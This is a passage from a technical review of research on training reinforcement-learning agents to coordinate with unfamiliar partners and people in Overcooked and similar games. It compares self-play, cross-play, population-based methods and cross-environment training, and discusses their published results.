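The clearest case of brittleness is the guessing game with Alice, Bob and the numbered bulbs, which Gessler and colleagues call the Button Game. Each of Alice's N buttons has its own two bulbs, an even-numbered one for a cat and an odd-numbered one for a dog, so she and Bob don't need to agree on a convention. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

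To see how large the gap could be, suppose each Alice always presses the same randomly chosen button, and each Bob has learned only the two bulbs for his partner's button. With a new Alice, Bob recognises the bulb one time in N and otherwise guesses, so he averages 10/N points instead of 10.

A small change to the wiring would turn this into a problem of conventions. If button a always lit bulb a, whichever animal Alice saw, she could tell Bob about the animal only through her choice of button. One pair might use button 0 for the cat and button 1 for the dog, and another pair might do the opposite. Each Bob would then guess wrong every time with the other pair's Alice. Practice in unfamiliar states can't help him, because he has already seen both bulbs many times in training.

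If a single policy would work well with every competent partner, the agents only need to learn it. Otherwise, they need to share a convention or work one out as they play.

Kang and colleagues measured a gap between self-play and cross-play scores that seems to come mainly from incompatible conventions. In their game, four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each go to a different goal. The 24 possible assignments are equally good. Self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners and 77 in cross-play. Every agent could see the whole grid, so full visibility doesn't by itself prevent incompatible conventions.

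### Training from other pairs' states

To find out which cause matters in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues tried to remove brittleness while leaving the agents' conventions alone. They trained ten agents in each of the five standard kitchens, first by ordinary self-play. Then they trained ten more with a method they call state augmentation, which works as follows:

1. Let every pair of the ten agents play some episodes together.
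2. Save every tenth state from these episodes in a common pool.
3. Train each agent by self-play, starting each episode from a random state in the pool.
4. Repeat this ten times over the course of training.

An episode might start with the cooks blocking each other in a corridor, or with a dish on a counter where the agent would never have put it. From then on, the agent plays only with a copy of itself. Two different agents never train together, so they cannot develop a shared convention through joint practice. Both groups of agents trained for the same total number of timesteps.

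| Kitchen | Plain self-play: own copy | Cross-play | Gap | State augmentation: own copy | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

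(Because of rounding, one of the gaps differs by a point from the scores beside it.)

In two kitchens, plain self-play agents did as well with each other as with their own copies. In the other three, some pairs also did as well as an agent with its own copy, while others made hardly any deliveries. After state augmentation, none of the pairs failed completely.

The plain agents' scores in Coordination Ring resemble the earlier example with the two directions. The agents averaged 214 with their copies. If five of the ten went each way and mismatched pairs scored nothing, the average in cross-play would be 95, and it was actually 96. This may be a coincidence, and the scores varied less from pair to pair than that split would produce. Gessler and colleagues also suspect that this kitchen has two equally good strategies, but they think these cause failures by leading the partner into unfamiliar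 states.

### How much of the gap is state coverage?

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures "can largely be attributed to poor state-coverage". How well the numbers support this depends on what we compare:

| Kitchen | Reduction in the gap | Rise in cross-play score, as a share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 40% | 86% |
| Forced Coordination | 87% | 90% |
| Counter Circuit | 58% | 78% |

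The two columns differ because state augmentation also made agents better with their own copies. In Coordination Ring, several of them found faster routines and scored around 300. The middle column understates the method's benefit, since the gap grows when an agent finds a faster routine that unfamiliar partners can't match. Some of the improvement in the right-hand column came from agents simply getting better at the task, so attributing all of it to coordination overstates the benefit.

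Unequal skill could explain part of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring. For example, six of the agents might score 300 with their copies and four might score 220, which would fit the published average. If every mixed pair did only as well as its weaker member does with a copy, the gap would be about 21 points. The actual gap is 71, so about 50 points would still need another explanation. Those points could come from states that the pool didn't contain or from conventions that state augmentation left in place.

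State augmentation may also have repaired more than brittleness. If an episode in Coordination Ring starts with one cook heading clockwise and the other counterclockwise, two copies of the agent have to resolve the conflict. They may learn to check each cook's position and the way each is facing, then follow whichever direction is easier from there. An agent that does this no longer relies on a fixed convention. In a game where both players can see everything, practice in more states can make a convention unnecessary, so brittleness and incompatible conventions are harder to separate than in the Button Game.

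The common pool may also have nudged all ten agents towards the same routines, even though they never trained together, because they practised from the same starting states. They were then tested with the agents whose play had filled the pool. The car makers in Hu and colleagues' example couldn't train like this, since they would need access to each other's cars. A stricter test would pair the ten agents with a new group that had trained from its own pool. If the scores held up, we could be more confident that the agents had learned to handle strangers in general.

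None of the partners was a human or a human model, so the experiment can't show whether wider state coverage would recover the performance lost with humans. A human may reach states that none of the ten agents reach, and then act in ways that none of them would.

The word "largely" seems right for Forced Coordination and defensible for the other two kitchens, as long as the claim is about agents trained by the same method. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked isn't suitable for testing zero-shot coordination, which is reasonable for the strict version of the problem. They accept that the game has been a challenging test of ad hoc teamwork, where partners differ more in skill and strategy.

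### Kitchens where state coverage is not enough

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to make conventions matter. A cook sees only the squares nearby, kitchens can have several ingredients, and the required recipe changes at random. A sign shows the current recipe, but in the hardest kitchens only one cook can see it. The other cook has to infer the recipe from their partner's behaviour.

In the experiments, the pair lost 20 points for each wrong dish. Because of this penalty, the cook who can't see the sign gains nothing on average by ignoring their partner and alternating between the two possible soups, which would otherwise score points.

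The new kitchens differ in how the informed cook can pass on the recipe:

- In Grounded Coordination, the cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both players for a while, at a small cost in points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but both players can see whether a delivery was correct. They can use this feedback to work out what each other's signals mean.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can put the right ingredient in the pot and hope that the partner takes the hint.

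Self-play agents did well with copies of themselves by inventing private codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. These codes failed with unfamiliar partners (cross-play), and the agents either stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. In the simpler Test-Time Protocol kitchen, they scored 145 with copies of themselves and −81 in cross-play, below the zero they would have scored by standing still. State augmentation raised the cross-play score only to −55.

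State augmentation helped more in the simpler Demo Cook kitchen, where it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, compared with about 170 for agents paired with a copy of themselves. One likely reason is that the hint there has an obvious meaning, whereas a code based on counters has none until two partners agree on it. An onion in the pot suggests onion soup, whoever put it there, so an agent that copes with more states can understand more partners.

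Other-play reached −3 in cross-play in the same Test-Time Protocol kitchen, which is much better than −81 but no better than doing nothing. Gessler and colleagues used it to shuffle the names of the two soup ingredients. This rules out codes such as "left counter means onion", but not "I put down the ingredient we need" or "I put down the ingredient we don't need", because both work whatever the ingredients are called. If one agent used the first of these conventions and its partner used the second, they would get every soup wrong.

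Benintendi and colleagues had more success in the simpler Demo Cook kitchen by adding a signal to other-play. Each agent receives a map of where its partner's network is attending, and training rewards the agent for attending to the same useful objects. This gave the best cross-play scores of the methods they compared. A human player has no attention map to send, so a human-AI team would need a substitute, such as tracking the person's gaze.

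### What cross-play misses in the two-pot kitchen

In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents wait at the top pot while people filled the bottom one. In Gessler and colleagues' experiment, however, self-play agents scored 278 both with their copies and with each other, so cross-play showed no coordination problem in this kitchen.

Both results make sense if separately trained agents tend to learn the same habit. The top pot is slightly quicker to load, so ten training runs could all learn to use it. Any two of these agents would work together perfectly. They would fail only with a partner who used the bottom pot, and cross-play among them would never include one.

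The scores fit this explanation. In the sketch of the kitchen, two fast agents earn about 270 points per episode with the one-pot routine and about 500 with both pots. The ten agents averaged 278, and each scored within a point or two of that average. But Gessler and colleagues don't report which pots these agents used, and a slow two-pot routine could produce the same score.

State augmentation didn't change the result either, with scores of 277 and 276. We would expect this if the whole group ignored the bottom pot, because the pool contains only states that the agents reach together. They may have put some onions in the bottom pot early on, when they played almost at random, but such states would have become rare as their habits formed. Even a very large pool would then lack the situations that arise when a human decides to use the bottom pot.

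This explanation is an inference from two studies with different code, networks and training settings. Carroll and colleagues saw the stall with people but didn't report cross-play scores. Gessler and colleagues, who measured cross-play, didn't test with people. Confirming the explanation would require testing a single set of agents both with people and in cross-play, and recording which pot each player used.

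Hu and colleagues tested the same agent both ways in Hanabi and found that the two measures can differ widely. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew the game but weren't experts. Each person played one game with a self-play agent and one with an agent trained by other-play.

| Agent | Score with people | Games lost early through mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 9.15 | 85% |
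| Other-play | 15.75 | 45% |

The self-play agent did well by the usual standard. It scored 23.99 with a copy of itself and 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed. This three-point drop was little indication that its score would fall by almost 15 points with human partners.

Some of that drop reflects the players' own skill, since the other-play agent also scored much lower with people than with other agents. But the two agents played with the same people and the same decks of cards, and their scores still differed by 6.6 points. The difference was much smaller in cross-play, where agents trained like the other-play agent averaged 22.07, only about a point more than the self-play agent. The cross-play figures aren't strictly comparable, because the agents that averaged 22.07 also varied in network design.

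Poor cross-play scores may also exaggerate how badly an agent would do with people. If two agents meet head-on in Coordination Ring and neither gives way, they can block each other for a long time, whereas a person can turn round and learn to go the other way. Cross-play can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well an agent would do with people, depending on which habits the agents share with each other and which they share with people.

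Later agents from Gessler and colleagues also help explain where the two-pot habit comes from. For OvercookedV2, they gave their agents a memory and extra network layers, and trained them by self-play in versions of the original kitchens where each cook could see only two squares in any direction. All the agents learned to use both pots in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues say earlier policies had struggled to do this.

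So self-play doesn't always lead to a one-pot routine, and weak learning probably explains part of the habit that Carroll and colleagues saw. It isn't clear which change made the difference, because the new agents also started each episode from random positions and so practised in a wider range of states. We also don't know how they would do with people, because Gessler and colleagues tested them in these kitchens only with copies of themselves. An agent that uses both pots may still expect its partner to fill and empty them in a particular order.

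## Training with a varied set of partners

If ten self-play agents have all learned to use only the top pot, training with the other nine would not prepare any of them for a person who uses the bottom one. An agent needs training partners that play differently from it and from each other. A fixed set of such partners is called a partner population, and the hard part is making it varied enough without recordings of people.

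### What an average hides

Given K fixed partners π₁ to π_K, the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest average return:

π* = argmax (1/K) · Σₖ J(π, πₖ)

The researchers draw a partner at random for each episode and train the agent to score as highly as possible with whoever it gets.

An agent can have a high average score across its partners and still fail completely with one of them. Suppose three of four partners in the two-pot kitchen serve only from the top pot and the fourth serves only from the bottom one. In this invented example, an agent that loads only the top pot might score 260 with each of the first three and 0 with the fourth, an average of 195. An agent that checks which pot its partner is using might lose some time and score 190 with all four. Training to maximise the average score would favour the first agent, even though it fails with one partner in four.

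Maximising the score with the worst partner would favour the careful agent. But a single partner who makes scoring impossible, such as one who never moves in Forced Coordination, would give every agent a worst score of zero. A compromise is to train more often with partners the agent currently does badly with.

### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues' method, fictitious co-play, builds its population from ordinary self-play agents:

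1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random seed, for a billion timesteps.
2. Save a copy of each agent, called a checkpoint, every ten million timesteps.
3. Keep three checkpoints per agent: the untrained one, the fully trained one, and the one whose score is closest to half the final score.
4. Freeze these 96 policies and train a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each episode.

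The seeds are meant to supply different conventions, such as going clockwise or counterclockwise, and the checkpoints are meant to supply different levels of skill. Because the partners are frozen, they can't adjust to the new agent, so it has to adjust to them.

Strouse and colleagues tested what each kind of variety contributed. They removed the earlier checkpoints, varied the partners' network designs, or did both. The scores are deliveries per 540-timestep episode, averaged over the five kitchens:

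| Training partners | With the human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three checkpoints, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Adding the earlier checkpoints more than doubled the score with the human proxy. The number of seeds mattered less. With all three checkpoints from each seed, the agent made 8.4 deliveries with the proxy when trained with four seeds, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. The 12 partners of mixed skill from four seeds therefore prepared the agent much better than 32 experts did.

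One likely reason is that an untrained partner contributes almost nothing, so the agent has to learn every part of the job that it can do alone. Strouse and colleagues also point out that people spend much of an episode standing still. A self-play agent rarely sees a partner do that.

### The 2021 study with people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people through the online research platform Prolific. Each played 20 one-minute episodes, four in each kitchen, with a different kind of agent each time. This makes the comparison between agents less sensitive to differences in people's skill than the one in Carroll and colleagues' study.

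The agent trained by fictitious co-play delivered the most soups overall. It outperformed the agent trained with a cloned human (t = 7.8), agents trained together in a population of 32 (t = 8.2), and the self-play agent (t = 12.3), with p < .001 for each comparison. Here t is the difference between two agents divided by its standard error. The agent trained with a cloned human also outperformed the self-play agent (t = 4.5, p < .001), in line with Carroll and colleagues' result.

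The delivery counts appear only in charts, but the payments allow a rough estimate of the average. Participants earned 10 cents per dish and an average bonus of $6.74, which comes to about 67 dishes in 20 episodes, or 3.4 per episode, averaged across all the agents.

After every two episodes, participants said which of the two partners they preferred. They favoured fictitious co-play over each alternative, but only narrowly over the human-trained agent (p = .047). In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, they sometimes preferred other agents.

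Strouse and colleagues also measured the habit behind the two-pot stall. In kitchens with two pots, they scored each player's pot use from 0 (both pots equally) to 1 (only one pot). People scored 0.14. The fictitious co-play agent scored 0.11, which means it used its preferred pot 55.5% of the time. All the other agents strongly preferred a single pot.

That includes the human-trained agent, although Carroll and colleagues found that theirs used both pots. Training with a cloned human therefore doesn't reliably remove the habit across the different recordings, networks and learning algorithms the two teams used. We also can't tell which partners removed it in fictitious co-play. Some of the 32 experts may have preferred the bottom pot, or the weaker partners may have left both pots in states the agent had to deal with.

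### Are half-trained agents like beginners?

Using checkpoints to represent skill assumes that a half-trained agent plays roughly like an inexperienced person. In *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024) tested this assumption in Overcooked. They found that self-play agents learn in a different pattern from people and that a partly trained agent behaves very differently from a less skilled person.

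A person who has just read the instructions knows that onions go in the pot, even if they are slow and take a poor route. A half-trained network has no instructions, and may have mastered one step of the recipe while still acting at random in another.

This objection concerns what the checkpoints represent, and it doesn't overturn the results with people. A partner that doesn't resemble anyone can still be useful in training if it makes the agent practise the right things. But the objection means that a population with three checkpoints per seed may still leave out the mistakes beginners make. Researchers still use checkpoints this way. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) trains its agents with a pool built from 16 self-play agents and includes intermediate checkpoints as lower skill levels.

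### Making the partners differ on purpose

Fictitious co-play leaves the variety between seeds to chance. Later methods try to produce it deliberately.

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), or MEP, trains the partners together and rewards them for making the population's behaviour hard to predict. Let π̄ be the average of the partners' action probabilities in a given state. Each partner receives the game's reward plus a small bonus proportional to the entropy of π̄, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, show how this entropy splits into two parts:

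H(π̄) = average randomness of each partner + disagreement between partners

If one partner always goes up and another always goes left, their average policy is half up and half left, with an entropy of one bit. Two identical partners who each choose up or left by coin toss have the same average policy and earn the same bonus. The bonus can therefore reward erratic partners as well as distinct ones.

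MEP also trains the final agent more often with partners it does badly with. It ranks the partners from easiest to hardest by the agent's current score and, in Teiletche and colleagues' version, makes the probability of drawing a partner proportional to its rank. With four partners, the agent meets the hardest one 40% of the time and the easiest 10%. In the earlier two-pot example, the agent that fails with the fourth partner would now average 156 points instead of 195, so training would favour the careful agent, which scores 190.

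Hidden-utility self-play (HSP) addresses a different limitation of ordinary populations, whose partners all try to maximise the game's score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* introduces HSP with the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Self-play partners therefore all make onion soup, and an agent trained with them spoils the soup of a person who dislikes onions and wants to cook tomatoes. HSP gives training partners an additional, randomly chosen hidden reward, which might favour handling tomatoes or standing in a certain place. In principle, such partners can reproduce any human strategy that doesn't adapt to the other player, which excludes the strategies of people who learn during the game to work around an agent's habits.

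CoMeDi, short for "cross-play optimized, mixed-play enforced diversity", adds partners one at a time and trains each to be incompatible with those already in the population. A new partner is rewarded for scoring well with a copy of itself and penalised for scoring well with the existing partner it suits best. In the Coordination Ring example, where matching directions earn 10 points, suppose the population already has a clockwise agent. With the weight of 0.25 that Teiletche and colleagues used for the penalty, another clockwise agent would score 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and a counterclockwise one 10 − 0 = 10. The new partner could also avoid the penalty by recognising an unfamiliar teammate and deliberately failing. To discourage this, CoMeDi starts some episodes with the new and existing partners together, then switches at a random moment to two copies of the new partner and rewards what they earn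 from there, so a new partner that had sabotaged the kitchen would have to recover from the damage to score well.

GAMMA, or generative agent modeling for multi-agent adaptation, learns to generate partners from recorded games. In the version Kang and colleagues describe, one part of a neural network compresses each recorded way of playing into a list of 16 numbers, and another part plays according to that list. Choosing new numbers produces a new partner, perhaps one whose style lies between two recorded ones. This gives the agent far more partners than the researchers trained or recorded, but the generator can only vary what it learned from the recordings. If everyone in the recordings used the top pot, the generator has little basis for producing a partner who prefers the bottom one.

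### When a population collapses

A large population of agents may play in only a few ways. Researchers call this mode collapse, and Teiletche and colleagues measured it in two games.

In one task, two agents have to meet at one of four equally good landmarks. The researchers trained five populations of four self-play agents, and the populations covered an average of 2.8 landmarks. In one population, all four agents had settled on the western landmark.

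That average is almost exactly what we would expect by chance. If each agent picks one of four landmarks at random, four agents cover 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴) = 2.7 landmarks on average. More seeds would solve this problem, because with 32 agents the chance of missing a particular landmark is about 1 in 10,000. But extra seeds won't help if every training run converges on the same solution, as may happen with the top pot.

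The other game was Overcooked, played in a kitchen called Large Room. A cook there has to start the pot with a separate action, and the pair also earns small rewards for individual steps. The researchers trained agents, which they call cooperators, with different populations and tested each agent with four scripted partners. One partner only fetched onions and filled pots, and a second did the same but also started the cooking. The other two only fetched dishes and served.

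In these tests, the cooperator labelled "Self-Play" trained with four separate self-play agents, not with a copy of itself as in ordinary self-play. The method is therefore a small version of fictitious co-play without the earlier checkpoints.

These cooperators put no onions in a pot with any of the four scripted partners. With the two serving partners, they did almost nothing and scored zero. With the partner that filled pots but never started them, they fetched a dish about 22 times per episode and served no soup. A cook can hold only one item, so they must have kept putting the dishes down and fetching more. They did well only with the partner that filled and started the pots, and there they served five or six soups per episode.

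Teiletche and colleagues trace this to the training partners, which had converged on fetching onions. A cooperator that always trains with onion carriers never has to carry onions itself. Adding earlier checkpoints didn't help, because they were less skilled versions of the same onion carriers.

Weak learning probably contributed too. Making a three-onion soup takes six actions to fetch and add the onions, and four more to start the pot, fetch a dish, take the soup and serve it. Onions therefore take up 60% of an ideal pair's steps, but they took up 80% of the populations' steps. The stronger evidence of weak learning is that serving made up 0% of steps, to the nearest percent, for all 20 self-play agents when paired with their own copies, whereas Carroll's and Strouse's self-play agents could deliver soup. These results show what happens when a kind of partner is missing, but they are weaker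 evidence about populations of competent agents.

### Partners written by a language model

Teiletche and colleagues' own method, PopGen, uses a large language model to describe different ways of playing, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot. The model generates about twice as many descriptions as needed, merges them into the best set, and turns each one into a short program that controls a cook. It then checks each program's play against its description, and a second model suggests corrections, for up to five attempts. In new Overcooked trials, the programs followed their descriptions only 63% of the time.

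Each population had four partners, except for fictitious co-play's, which had twelve. The scores below are averages over five training runs with their standard errors:

| Scripted partner | PopGen | Self-play agents | Fictitious co-play | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills pots only | 36 ± 18 | 12 ± 0 | 12 ± 0 | 17 ± 4 | 11 ± 0 |
| Fills and starts pots | 341 ± 66 | 242 ± 117 | 150 ± 93 | 113 ± 70 | 81 ± 44 |
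| Fetches dishes and serves | 53 ± 29 | 0 | 0 | 2 ± 2 | 141 ± 18 |
| Waits for soup, then serves | 53 ± 29 | 0 | 0 | 2 ± 2 | 112 ± 20 |
| Average of all four | 121 | 63 | 41 | 34 | 86 |
| Lowest score in each run | 31 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 |

PopGen has the highest average, but about 70% of its points come from a single partner. CoMeDi did better with both serving partners. The average is even less informative for self-play agents, because an agent that fails with three of the four partners still averages 63.

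The bottom row shows each run's score with its worst partner, averaged over the five runs. PopGen also has the highest score here, but its average of 31 has a standard deviation of 45. Because scores can't be negative, a spread this wide over five runs means at least one run scored about 11 or less. Other cooperators earned roughly that much from small rewards without serving any soup. So PopGen made complete failure less common but did not prevent it.

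In a separate test, the researchers kept the population at eight partners but varied how many were distinct. With only one or two kinds of partner, every cooperator scored about zero with at least one scripted partner. With three or more, the average worst score rose to as much as 39. This is good evidence that variety itself helped, since the amount of training stayed the same.

The comparison with other methods is less convincing. PopGen's training partners and the test partners are all scripted cooks with a recognisable role, so the test suits PopGen better than methods whose training partners are neural networks. The language model had no access to the test behaviours, but "only fills pots" is an obvious role for it to generate. The cooperators trained for four million timesteps in a single kitchen, compared with a billion in Strouse and colleagues' experiments. No people took part, so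 Teiletche and colleagues say a human study is still needed.

### Partners that avoid certain states

Kang and colleagues create variety by making some states costly for the training partners, a method they call state blocking. In Coordination Ring, for example, penalising a partner for carrying onions along one side of the loop should make it learn to go round the other way. The partner still has to deliver soup, so its behaviour is unusual but purposeful. If s̃ is the blocked state, the partner's reward after moving to state s′ is

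r̃ = r − α / (distance between s′ and s̃ + ε)

The penalty grows as the partner gets closer to the blocked state, α sets its strength, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A single network can play all these partners because it receives the blocked state as an input. It learns by self-play, while the main agent trains alongside it on the game's ordinary reward. The main agent plays half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with a partner that is avoiding some state. The main agent isn't told which state the partner is avoiding.

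Blocking the only square next to the onions would produce a useless partner. The method therefore estimates how much blocking each state would lower the expected return, and gradually blocks the most damaging states less often.

In the game where four agents must reach four different goals, state blocking scored 957 in cross-play, compared with 236 for fictitious co-play and 77 for self-play. It also had the best cross-play scores in four of the five Overcooked kitchens and came within a few points of self-play in Asymmetric Advantages. However, the researchers tuned the penalty strength and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, using results from those same kitchens, while the other methods mostly ran with standard settings. This gives state blocking an advantage in the comparison.

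Forty people then played 35 one-minute episodes each, one for each combination of seven methods and five kitchens. They didn't know which method they were playing with, and the order varied between participants. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, and participants rated it highest for coordination.

State blocking also had the fewest collisions per delivery, where a collision means that a player tried to move and was blocked. Kang and colleagues give the values only in a chart. The measure is hard to interpret because an agent that delivers more soup will look better even if it bumps into people just as often. State blocking averaged 2.9 deliveries and self-play averaged 1.2, so if each had six collisions per episode, state blocking would have about two collisions per delivery and self-play would have five. Part of the difference in collisions per delivery may therefore reflect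 the difference in deliveries.

### Cross-play and people disagree

Kang and colleagues tested the same methods in cross-play and with people, so we can compare the two. The table also includes E3T, a method that doesn't use a population. Its agent learns to predict its partner's next action, and trains with a copy of itself that takes random actions 30% of the time. The cross-play figures are averages of the published scores for the five kitchens.

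| Method | Cross-play score | Deliveries per episode with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

State blocking ranks first on both measures, but the other methods rank very differently on the two. Fictitious co-play had higher cross-play scores than E3T and MEP in every kitchen, but made fewer deliveries with people. Kang and colleagues don't say whether the delivery counts include soups that the human served. If the counts exclude those soups, an agent that left the serving to its partner would look worse than it was.

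Fictitious co-play had only a small advantage over self-play here, whereas it won clearly in 2021. The choice of checkpoints may explain the difference. Kang and colleagues used ten seeds and saved each agent after 10, 20 and 30 million timesteps, so the population contained no untrained partners and perhaps few weak ones. In Strouse and colleagues' experiments, removing the weaker partners reduced performance more than any other change.

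The E3T result bears on whether a training partner has to resemble a person or only has to be noisy. Training with a noisy copy of the agent and the prediction task was enough to more than double self-play's deliveries with people. When Kang and colleagues removed the blocked partners from their method, state blocking, its cross-play scores matched E3T's in every kitchen, as expected, since it also uses random actions and prediction. The blocked partners therefore account for the rise in cross-play scores from 126 to 279. With people, adding them raised deliveries only from 2.6 to 2.9.

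The self-play agents in this study probably didn't have the one-pot habit. In Asymmetric Advantages, they scored 500 with their copies, which matches the sketch's prediction for a pair using both pots. The prediction for one pot is about 270. State blocking still did better than these agents with human partners. This suggests that learning to use the second pot isn't enough to make a self-play agent a good partner in that kitchen, but Kang and colleagues don't report which pots the players used or how often the agent stood waiting.

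## Training in many different kitchens

Most of the agents discussed so far were tested in the kitchen where they had learned to play. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of their five kitchens. In 2019 they suggested, but didn't run, an experiment in which a single agent would learn to work in arbitrary kitchens. It would meet many more states and might need "more general coordination protocols" to handle them. They thought self-play might then work, because the agent would have to learn the same protocols that people use.

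### What happens to the one-pot habit

In a single kitchen, "use the top pot" and "use the pot nearest the onions" can lead an agent to the same pot. Suppose a pair earns 260 points with the top pot, which is nearer the onions, and 160 with the other. Both rules earn 260, so self-play training doesn't favour either. If the pots move between episodes and the top one is nearer only half the time, "use the top pot" averages 210 points, while "use the pot nearest the onions" still earns 260. The first rule does even worse if some kitchens have no pot at the top. To score well across these kitchens, the agent has to look for a pot instead of walking to a memorised square.

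Varying the kitchen removes the original habit, which was tied to a location, but the agent can still learn another one-pot routine, "use the pot nearest the onions." In Asymmetric Advantages, this rule would still leave the agent waiting at the top pot. A habit can survive if it works in every training kitchen, so to unlearn this one, the agent also needs kitchens where the rule fails, for example because only the other cook can reach the nearer pot.

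### Cross-environment cooperation

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran a version of the 2019 experiment. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), is ordinary self-play in a kitchen that changes from episode to episode. If J_m is the return in kitchen m, the aim is

π* = argmax E[J_m(π, π)], with m drawn at random from the possible kitchens

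A program builds each kitchen as follows:

1. Pick one of the five original kitchens at random and remove everything except the walls and counters.
2. Place an onion dispenser, a dish dispenser, a pot and a serving point where the cooks can reach them.
3. Place a second set on any counters that are still free.
4. Put the cooks on random floor squares, one on each side if a counter divides the room.
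5. Turn the kitchen by 90 degrees half the time, and fill the space around it with walls to make a nine-by-nine grid.
6. Start again if the objects are in the same places as in a kitchen reserved for testing.

This can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 kitchens. The five original kitchens are among those reserved for testing, so the agent never trains in them. But it trains in rooms of the same shape, so only the arrangement of the objects is new to it.

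### A small test with two destinations

Jha and colleagues first tried the idea in a simple game. Two players start on opposite sides of a small grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. Self-play agents settle on a convention, such as red going up and blue going down, and fail with a partner who learned the opposite. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a varied set of frozen partners, does better in the original grid but fails when the squares move.

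The CEC agents trained with random starting positions and goals, but never on the original grid. They scored 0.931 on that grid when paired with separately trained partners, while a player who responded perfectly to its partner would score 0.955. The difference equals arriving less than two timesteps late.

The researchers then added a pair of pink squares, so that the players could earn points on either colour. This doubled the number of equally good solutions from two to four. All the scores below are with unfamiliar partners:

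| Training | Goals | Original grid | New grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEC | One pair | 0.931 | 0.966 |
| CEC | Two pairs | 0.404 | 0.446 |
| Fictitious co-play | Two pairs | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| Self-play | Two pairs | 0.083 | 0.004 |

CEC still did best, but its score fell by more than half. The players now had to agree on a colour as well as on who went where, and training on varied grids helped much less with that.

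### Results in Overcooked

For the main experiment, Jha and colleagues trained six agents with each method, for three billion timesteps per agent. The other methods were self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T, which pairs the agent with a partly random copy of itself. Agents using these other methods trained separately in each of the five original kitchens.

CEC averaged 130.5 points in cross-play across those kitchens, more than all three, even though only the CEC agents were new to the kitchens. An extra 100 million timesteps of self-play in the test kitchen raised its score. CEC also did best in 100 newly generated kitchens, where the fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero every time, but the extra training in one kitchen made it do worse there.

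To check that the six CEC agents hadn't all learned the same habit, the researchers also paired them with agents from the other methods. The CEC agents did about as well with these partners as agents from population-based methods did.

Eighty people then played 200-timestep episodes, half of them in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. CEC scored higher with them than self-play and fictitious co-play (p < .001 for fictitious co-play), but lower than E3T. Participants still rated the CEC agents more highly, with or without the extra training, and rated the version with extra training significantly above E3T (p < .01).

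Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC gives way to people even when doing so loses points, and it had the fewest collisions on average. An agent can avoid collisions by doing less, so the collision count alone doesn't show better coordination. But participants rated CEC the most adaptable and least frustrating partner, which makes that explanation less likely. The score comparison favours E3T because its agents had trained in the kitchens where people played.

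### How new were the new kitchens?

Training in random kitchens doesn't by itself produce a capable agent. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) trained agents by self-play in kitchens with randomly placed walls and objects. The best of these agents averaged 4 points per episode in the five original kitchens, compared with 217 for agents that had trained there. About a quarter of the random kitchens were impossible to solve, and many others needed long, inefficient routes. The agents also trained for only about 400 million timesteps. A more elaborate method, in which a second network learns to design the kitchens, reached 13 points.

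CEC avoids impossible kitchens by building on five known floor plans, but this makes its test easier. In a later version of their paper, Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained the CEC agents and tested them in 32 other kitchens, many of them mirrored, rotated or narrowed versions of a simple square room. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup every 43 episodes. The researchers call this analysis preliminary and conclude that the agents' strategies depended on the five original layouts.

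This seriously limits the claim that CEC teaches cooperation in general. But the test for these 32 kitchens pairs agents with copies of themselves, and failing to make soup with a copy is a more basic problem than poor coordination. The result is therefore little evidence of how the agents would do with unfamiliar partners.

### Varying the partners as well

In the first attempt to combine CEC with varied partners, Jha and colleagues trained agents in many kitchens with E3T's partner, which took random actions half the time. Cross-play scores in the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. The researchers think the agents needed a larger network and longer training to handle the extra noise.

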